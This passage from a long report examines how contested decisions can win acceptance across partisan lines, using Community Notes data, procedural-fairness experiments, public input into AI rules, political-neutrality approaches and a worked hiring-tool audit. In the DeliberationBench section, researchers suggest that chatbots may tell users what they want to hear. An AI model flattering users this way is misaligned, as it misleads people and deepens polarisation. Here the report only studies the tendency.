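These participants saw notes that had already passed X's test, and few notes do. X published 91,670, or about 11%, of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, summarises an earlier study in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). That study found that 8.3% of notes proposed up to January 2025 were published. The board also cites a finding that 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note never displayed one.

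The notes that do appear are often late. Estimates of the average delay after the original post are 26 hours and 65.7 hours, depending on the data used. By the time a note becomes visible, about 80% of the engagement with the post has typically happened. Laprevotte cites research in which notes reduced the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, but also a study that found only limited effects on misinformation across the platform. Both findings make sense if notes work well but arrive after most people have seen the post.

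Some notes go unpublished because they have too few ratings, not because they failed to win over both camps. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the main model's other requirements but scored below 0.40. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them, like Note B with 50 raters. Many would never get more because raters had moved on. Among the older notes in this position, 44% received no further ratings that counted after the first day.

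To rescue such notes, Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support from each camp is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger. Extra safeguards include a check that one more hostile rating would not change the result. In a test on past data, the proposal would have added 35,945 notes. It would also have published the notes that X chose too, a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, who are less likely to have sought out the topic. These users rated the additional notes helpful 86% of the time, about as often as the notes that only X's system published (87%) but less often than X's published notes overall (91%).

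### Meta's version

Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes a system very similar to X's, in which contributors must submit ten ratings before their votes count. Meta says it does not want to be the arbiter of truth.

Meta also changed what happens to a misleading post. Under the fact-checking programme, which it still runs in other countries, Meta can show a post to fewer people after a fact-checker rates it false. A community note doesn't affect how far a post spreads. This approach may appeal to Republicans who see removal as censorship, but seem too weak to Democrats who want platforms to act against false content. Since Meta changed the decision-maker and the penalty together, we can't tell from public reactions to the new system which change mattered more.

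By September 2026, Meta had more than 1.4 million Community Notes contributors in the United States and had published over 50,000 notes. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) points out that this is only about 0.036 published notes per contributor, and warns that people may lose interest if their work never appears. Laprevotte, citing the Oversight Board, reports that Meta publishes 6% of proposed notes, an even smaller share than X does.

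Meta has begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It says it will publish notes there, and move away from fact-checkers, only once it is confident the system works. The Oversight Board's *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The board also said Meta had not yet shared its criteria for deciding when a country is ready.

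### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025 X has let outside developers submit notes written by AI. Human contributors rate these notes like any others, so people still decide which ones appear. This may help with acceptance, since a computer algorithm scored poorly as a decision-maker in Martel and colleagues' survey. A language model with a political slant could propose one-sided notes, but they would need support from both camps to appear.

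AI doesn't solve the shortage of raters and could make it worse. If the number of notes grows faster than the number of willing raters, each note will receive fewer ratings, and more will fall short of the threshold. Researchers have also used AI to combine several proposed notes into a single "supernote" that is more likely to win broad support. This reduces the work for raters, who can concentrate on one good draft.

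### Were the fact-checkers biased against Republicans?

In English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, Renault and colleagues found that X's notes, which require agreement between users from both camps, flagged Republicans far more often than Democrats. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both justified the move away from professional fact-checkers by saying that the fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. If that bias explained why platforms penalised Republicans more often, the difference should have largely disappeared in the notes.

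| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that were rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of notes rated helpful | 30% | 70% |

Republican posts attracted 60% of proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful. If Democrats had proposed more notes because they disliked Republican posts, the requirement for agreement should have filtered out many of the unfair ones and reduced the imbalance. The requirement did filter out most notes on Joe Biden's posts, where users proposed 1,011 and only 13 were rated helpful.

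In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats wrote more than Republicans, so post volume does not explain the gap in flagged posts either. The gap appeared on every topic and was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts, and narrowest on the economy, where they wrote 64%.

This is strong evidence against the idea that fact-checkers' politics created the whole difference. It doesn't show that every fact-checker was fair, or that they chose their topics evenly. Renault and colleagues also counted each party's posts, but not how many people saw them. If Republican posts reached more readers, they could have attracted more notes and more ratings, and a note needs many ratings to pass. The researchers adjusted for follower numbers when they compared the success of proposed notes, which partly addresses this problem.

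Replacing the fact-checkers will therefore not give the parties equal totals. Republicans who distrusted the fact-checkers themselves may find the new system fairer, but those who saw the unequal totals as proof of bias can make the same complaint about the new system.

### Agreement is not the same as truth

The model measures only whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful, not whether it is accurate. Note A, which one camp loved and the other rejected, might be accurate, and Note B might be a mistake that both camps share.

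Defenders can answer that the two go together in practice. According to Laprevotte, small, politically balanced crowds have matched professional fact-checkers in accuracy, and medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The vaccine result is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it covers only the notes X published. It shows that X rarely published false notes about vaccines, but doesn't show whether it corrected most false claims.

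The accuracy of notes may also depend on the experts they are supposed to replace. The Oversight Board cites research showing that professional fact-checkers are among the most-cited sources in published notes on X. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, contributors will have fewer reliable sources to link to.

Agreement is a weaker guide where society divides along several lines. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's model places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints "to avoid overfitting", which means mistaking random patterns in the data for real ones. X expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. In the United States, a single scale may capture much of the conflict between the parties. Elsewhere, two parties might disagree about economics but share a prejudice against an ethnic minority. A false note about that minority could then win support from both parties and appear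 to bridge a divide. An expert who advised the Oversight Board added that the scale might not be political at all. If contributors mostly divided over a football star, the system would look for agreement between that player's fans and critics. The American results are therefore a poor guide to how notes would work in a country with ethnic or religious conflict, for example.

### Corrections that one camp can block

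Because a note needs support from both camps, either camp can block it. This matters most for divisive claims. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, told the Oversight Board that notes tend to appear on low-stakes content, while polarising claims about elections and crises often go uncorrected.

One argument for a high bar is that it protects the credibility of the notes that pass. If X published notes that half its users considered partisan, those users might stop trusting the rest. But some notes went unpublished only because they had too few ratings, and X could publish more of those without lowering its standard for agreement.

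A warning about a false claim can help even people who are less inclined to trust its source. In Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment, flags from experts made Trump supporters rate misleading posts as 5.5 points more misleading. A system that waits for these people's approval before correcting false claims gives up that benefit.

Platforms could combine the methods. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested to the Oversight Board that certified fact-checkers' notes should appear automatically or that their votes should count for more. This would be quicker and would probably cover more contested claims, but it would give extra power to the group that Republicans and Democrats disagreed about most in Martel and colleagues' survey. A large, qualified lay panel might be better for urgent disputes, since the parties rated such panels more similarly, but someone would have to recruit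 and pay its members.

### Can organised raters game the system?

The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as "not helpful". The note, which corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, had earned helpful status about three hours after it was proposed but lost it about a day later. The timing does not prove that the campaign caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged followers to vote on notes.

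Simulations suggest that such campaigns can work. In one that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted. Other researchers found that accounts could also pretend to belong to opposite camps and agree on a note. The Oversight Board worries that AI will make large networks of fake accounts cheaper to run. It advised Meta not to launch notes in countries with a history of organised disinformation.

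Platforms have some defences. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it admits them at random from a waiting list. Both platforms lock a note's status after two weeks, which limits later attacks but also preserves the result of an early one.

The proposed publication rule would make notes harder to suppress but easier to push through. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current system, compared with 5.6% if X added the proposed rule. Five accounts could promote 4.0% of their targets under the current system, compared with 17.7% with the added rule. Outsiders can run such tests on X because it releases its ratings. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish similar data, but in September 2026 the board was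 still asking Meta to give researchers access before expanding to countries where the risks may be higher.

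## How can a lab or regulator run a process that opponents accept?

After choosing who decides, whether experts, a jury or a cross-party vote, a lab or regulator still has to choose the procedure. Fair procedures make people somewhat more willing to accept results they dislike. But in most experiments, whether people like the result matters more, so a fair procedure will win over only some opponents. Visible rigging can also alienate people who might otherwise have accepted the result.

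### When fair process helps and when the result matters more

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) compared the influence of the decision procedure and the outcome in 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students. In some, participants read about a proposal, such as banning religious symbols in schools, then learned who had decided and what they chose. In others, school classes decided whether to give money to charity or spend it on a celebration.

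In one experiment, 312 adults read that either local voters or school administrators had decided on the ban. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a local vote raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.285, and each full point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. By making the process seem fairer, the vote therefore raised acceptance by

0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108.

The vote had almost no other effect. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.397, about four times as much as the vote did. A small part of that increase (0.074) arose because people who got their way also judged the process fairer. Across all the experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues estimate that the result had about twice the effect of the procedure. A direct vote was probably the most effective procedure they tried, and it rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives decided.

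Twelve of the experiments kept the type of procedure the same and varied a detail, such as whether the vote was secret. Only one of these details significantly changed acceptance. When the organisers made classes vote again to help the side that had lost, acceptance fell by 0.135. This was a single experiment with 210 students, but it suggests that people punish obvious manipulation more than they reward small improvements.

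In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2020) are more optimistic about public participation. In twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants considered a participatory process fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the outcome. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can think a process is fair and still be unwilling to accept its outcome.

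Evidence from platforms supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about divisive posts. The researchers attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users, but chose at random whether the post stayed up. These participants saw specific decisions and believed they were real, whereas those in Martel and colleagues' survey had only imagined disagreeing with a panel.

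Perceived legitimacy was measured on a scale with a 20-point range. Moving from strong disagreement with a decision to strong agreement raised it by about 7.4 points. The expert panel scored only 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury. None of the four processes significantly reduced the effect of disagreement, though the study was small and could have missed a modest difference.

One safeguard, the right to appeal to an internal review board, did help people who lost out. In nine online surveys for *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), Americans rated short descriptions of algorithmic decisions, including hiring decisions, from -100 (not legitimate) to 100. Some of the descriptions mentioned this right to appeal.

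| Decision | No appeal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the person | 33 | 36 |
| Bad for the person | -4 | 18 |
| Good for the person, partly based on race | -34 | -25 |
| Bad for the person, partly based on race | -44 | -33 |

An appeal closed more than half the gap in ratings between good and bad results, but it did not make up for the use of race in a decision. Compared with telling people only that a computer had decided, annual independent audits changed ratings by no more than 3 points and sometimes lowered them. Impact assessments never helped. Martin and Waldman did not compare Democrats with Republicans, and they told people that race was used without giving a reason. People might be more forgiving of an employer that said it was using race to remedy past discrimination.

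Hearing from the other side may also help. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people on three work-related policies, including the use of race and gender in hiring. An AI interviewer had recorded people talking about their lives and opinions for about 45 minutes each. Some participants explored a chart that arranged these people by their predicted support for the policy, and listened to clips of them describing their experiences. All participants encountered decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who had used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently keener to talk to people who disagreed with them.

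### Five ways to reduce suspicion

A lab can begin by stating openly what a change is for. The reaction to Google's hidden instructions and Orchinik and Rand's experiments on warnings both suggest that concealing the purpose is especially damaging. However, a clear statement gives opponents something definite to oppose, and it can create legal risk. If an employer writes that it wants to change the racial balance of its hires, a plaintiff who shares the Office of Legal Counsel's view can quote that as evidence of intentional discrimination.

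It also helps to separate measuring a gap from deciding what to do about it. Most Republicans in the Leadership Conference's poll supported testing AI for bias, but those in Mourali and colleagues' experiments mostly rejected equal-impact algorithms. Many people who reject a remedy may therefore still support measuring the gap. If one team does both jobs, its critics can suspect that it chose the measure to justify the remedy. The drawback of separating them is that an organisation can publish gaps for years without correcting any, as New York's law on hiring tools allows.

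The organisation should set its metrics and decision rules before it knows the results. Otherwise each side can pick the metric that favours it. New Haven acted too late when it discarded its firefighters' exam results after seeing them, and the Swedish classes that had to vote again faced a similar change. No experiment on AI has isolated the benefit of setting rules early, and a rule set in advance can turn out to be a bad one. If it does, the organisation can let the current result stand, correct the rule for the next round and publish its reasons.

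Opponents can also design a test together, which researchers call adversarial collaboration. They agree on a method, say beforehand what each expects to find, and often appoint a neutral person to settle disputes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the practice, used it with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as the neutral party, they reanalysed the data and reported in 2023 that happiness stopped rising only among the least happy people.

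Joint design could have helped the Washington Post's test of chatbots, because the results depended heavily on the instructions. If the reporter and OpenAI had agreed on those first, they would have had less to argue about afterwards. But joint design is slow and depends on finding opponents who care about the answer. It can also produce a weak test that avoids embarrassing either side. It is also unclear whether ordinary partisans would trust the result more, since those who distrust a lab may also distrust any critic who works with it.

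Finally, the organisation can ask everyone whether they would accept the same rule if it hurt the other side. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggested a similar question as a remedy for double standards but did not test it. Asking probably works best before results come in, when nobody has a position to defend. The question is less useful when the two cases differ in ways that matter. A liberal may say, for example, that favouring women is different from favouring men because of past discrimination. But they at least have to state the difference, so a conservative can dispute it.

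These choices are probably most useful when people expect unfairness. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, argue that this expectation plays a key part in how people react to decisions by an authority from an opposing group. For instance, a Democratic regulator who audits a right-wing chatbot needs to address that suspicion before announcing a result.

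### Asking the public to help write the rules

Some AI companies have asked the public how models should behave. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans chosen to reflect the population submitted and ranked priorities for making AI safe, in an exercise run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI had promised to consider and respond to the findings.

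In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used Polis, an online platform for deliberation, to collect the public's views. They turned these views into a "constitution", or written list of principles, and trained a language model to follow it.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles. But the article objects that the method is a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. A party with 45% support could lose every disputed clause. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for later publishing a 79-page constitution for its models without mentioning the experiment. It argues that publishing principles makes them transparent but doesn't give the public any authority over them.

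OpenAI tried a larger version for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

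OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. After internal review, it adopted some and deferred or rejected others. It chose the prompts itself and did not check the final proposals with participants. It acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". The 80% figure is an average across many subjects, so it is weak evidence of whether Democrats and Republicans agree on the political questions where most disputes arise.

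Another approach is to have people discuss a subject before they give their opinions. Meta and Stanford University ran a forum on generative AI with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Meta, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, 2024). In November 2025 they held another, on AI agents, with 503 people in India and the United States. Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere also took part, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. A forum that several companies share is harder to dismiss as one company's publicity, but each company still decides what to do with the findings.

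Discussions like these take up a lot of participants' time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested giving each person an AI agent that interviews them and then argues on their behalf. The 746 participants found this more satisfactory and fairer than giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, though most would still rather have joined the discussion themselves. Using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Even in the direct discussions, each participant spoke only with AI agents, so the study doesn't show how people respond to real opponents.

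Agents also create new ways to gain an unfair advantage. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents divided a budget between four AI safety priorities. Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 - half the sum of the differences between the two budgets.

If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity would be 80. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if they spoke later, or if they ran on Anthropic's Claude. A public body using this method would have to equalise the agents, or people who wrote better instructions would get more say.

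AI summaries can distort public input too. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research showing that language models systematically under-represent minority views when they summarise many contributions. If most participants in a consultation are Democrats, a model's summary could make Republicans' objections look rarer than they were.

It's also unclear whether people want companies to run these exercises. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States, in which people generally preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies. But *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in 21 countries in which people preferred regulation by AI developers. The two studies covered different countries and asked different questions, and opinion may have changed between them.

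### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

Public discussion can also provide a standard for judging a model's political influence. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same policy questions again. The change in their answers suggests what the public might think if it had more time and information.

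In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing this change with the effect of talking to a chatbot. They used four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and chatbots. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, either about one group of these proposals or about travel.

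Conversations about the proposals tended to move opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. The link was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), and it held within each party. Conversations about travel showed no such link. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects on people's views.

However, the average distance between Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly after the chatbot conversations, whereas it fell by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a person with opposing politics to tell users what they want to hear.

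The parties can accept this benchmark without agreeing on which way a model should move opinion, as long as they accept that deliberative polls are a fair way for people to change their minds. A conservative who suspects that the experts and briefing materials lean left might not. The benchmark also doesn't measure how strongly a model influences people, because a model that moved everyone twice as far in the same directions would have the same correlation. It also goes out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They advise against training models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

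### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that even a well-run process can't produce a perfectly neutral chatbot. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject, and the midpoint between left and right is also a political position. A chatbot that stays silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

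Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think developers should aim for some neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it.

| Approach | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, and refusing only one side is itself biased |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can still favour a side |
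| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label warns that an answer is biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It may reinforce what users already believe |
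| System transparency | The developer describes the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants | Most current models lean the same way |

Stray's balanced answers are a form of reasonable pluralism, and Anthropic's mirrored prompts test for something close to uniform neutrality. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by giving every user the same left-leaning answer.

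Researchers can compare the slant of two models without knowing where perfect neutrality lies, as Stray did with approval ratings, so the impossibility argument doesn't justify giving up on measurement. It does rule out a company's claim that its model has no politics at all. Fisher and colleagues suggest that companies instead publish a "political nutrition label" listing a model's leanings on different kinds of issue and where they might come from. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label, and the parties could easily fight over that too.

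### The hiring tool, from first measurement to appeal

The same ideas apply to the employer whose tool selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The employer first publishes its aim of hiring people who will do the job well and giving equally capable applicants the same chance. It rules out different cutoffs by race or sex, because federal law forbids them.

Next, before anyone calculates the results, it publishes the three measures it will use: the impact ratio, the share of selected people who do well, and the share of capable applicants selected. It also commits to looking for a change if the impact ratio is below 0.8, the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance, and capable applicants' chances of selection differ between groups by more than 5 percentage points. It will adopt a change that doesn't use group membership if the change at least halves that difference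 and loses no more than 5% of good hires.

A civil rights group and a group opposed to racial preferences each choose an expert. The two experts probably disagree about whether the employer's performance records reflect prejudice, so they design a test. Outside managers will rate samples of past employees' work without seeing names, and the experts will compare these ratings with the originals. Each expert writes down what result would change their mind. Both also approve the employer's rule before they know which group is A and which is B, so neither can tell whom it will help.

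Suppose the test shows no serious problem with the records. A separate team then reports an impact ratio of 0.6, without recommending anything. In each group, 80% of those selected do well, but the tool selects 80% of capable applicants from group A and only 60% from group B. The rule requires the employer to look for a change, so it tries removing features that stand in for group membership, such as postcodes. The gap between the selection rates for capable applicants falls from 20 percentage points to half a point, and the number of good hires falls from 64 to 61, a loss of 4.7%. Both figures meet the rule, so the employer adopts the change.

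Rejected applicants can ask a review board to correct their data and reconsider their applications. Either expert can also appeal if the employer does not follow its published rule. After a year, the team measures the gaps again. Each side would still have objections.

| Stage | A liberal critic | A conservative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | It rules out favouring a group to make up for past discrimination | Equalising chances between groups is already a racial goal |
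| Measures | Outside managers may share the prejudices of the original ones | Equal success rates show that the tool was fair to begin with |
| Change | The ratio is still only 0.78, and separate cutoffs would have found 63 good hires | The employer gave up three good hires to narrow a gap between groups |
| Appeal | It puts the burden on people the tool has already rejected | The board might quietly use appeals to balance the numbers |

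The process can't settle the objections about the aim, because they concern what fairness is, but it may do better with the others. For example, the experts could agree to use managers of different backgrounds, and the board could publish how often it grants appeals from each group. A conservative might also sue, using the employer's published aim as evidence, so an employer in the United States would need legal advice before copying this example.

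### Could balance, vetoes or openness backfire?

Critics of balance worry that it makes weak claims look as good as strong ones. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", and their own tests found something like it. They asked models questions about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought should be answered directly, but an older Claude model presented several views 69% of the time. A lab can reduce this risk by reserving balance for disputes about values and by giving opponents a say in how to test a factual claim, but not in the answer. If the outside managers' ratings matched the originals, the liberal expert would have to accept the result or explain what went wrong. However, many questions mix facts and values, and someone has to separate them.

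Giving opponents a formal role can also let them block decisions. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Most decisions need four votes, so three members can stop an investigation, whether or not they act in good faith. In 2019 and again in 2025, vacancies left the commission with fewer than four members, so it could not vote on enforcement.

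The FEC's four-vote rule prevents one party from using election law against the other. The FTC has no such rule and had no commissioner from the opposition party when it proposed its policy on AI bias, so critics could easily portray the policy as partisan.

One compromise is to let opponents help design tests and publish their dissent, but not veto the results. The organisation also needs to say in advance what happens if the two sides can't agree. If the default is to leave the hiring tool alone, anyone who likes the tool gains by stalling. The uncooperative agents in the budget simulations showed that obstruction can benefit those who use it. The employer could instead set a deadline, after which it runs both experts' preferred tests and publishes both sets of results.

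The last objection is that openness gives opponents material for attacks. They could quote the ratio of 0.6 without the equal success rates, or the success rates without the ratio. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also suggested that bad news about bias may do more harm than reassurance does good. Publishing all the measures together on a date set in advance won't prevent selective quotation, but it makes it easier to expose. A lab can also keep some test questions secret until after the test, so that nobody can tune a model to them.

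Secrecy is also risky because critics can present anything that leaks as proof of a cover-up. But openness offers little protection against officials determined to investigate. NewsGuard, which says its rating criteria are public, still faced the FTC's costly demand for its records. A small auditor might not survive a similar demand, however fair its process.
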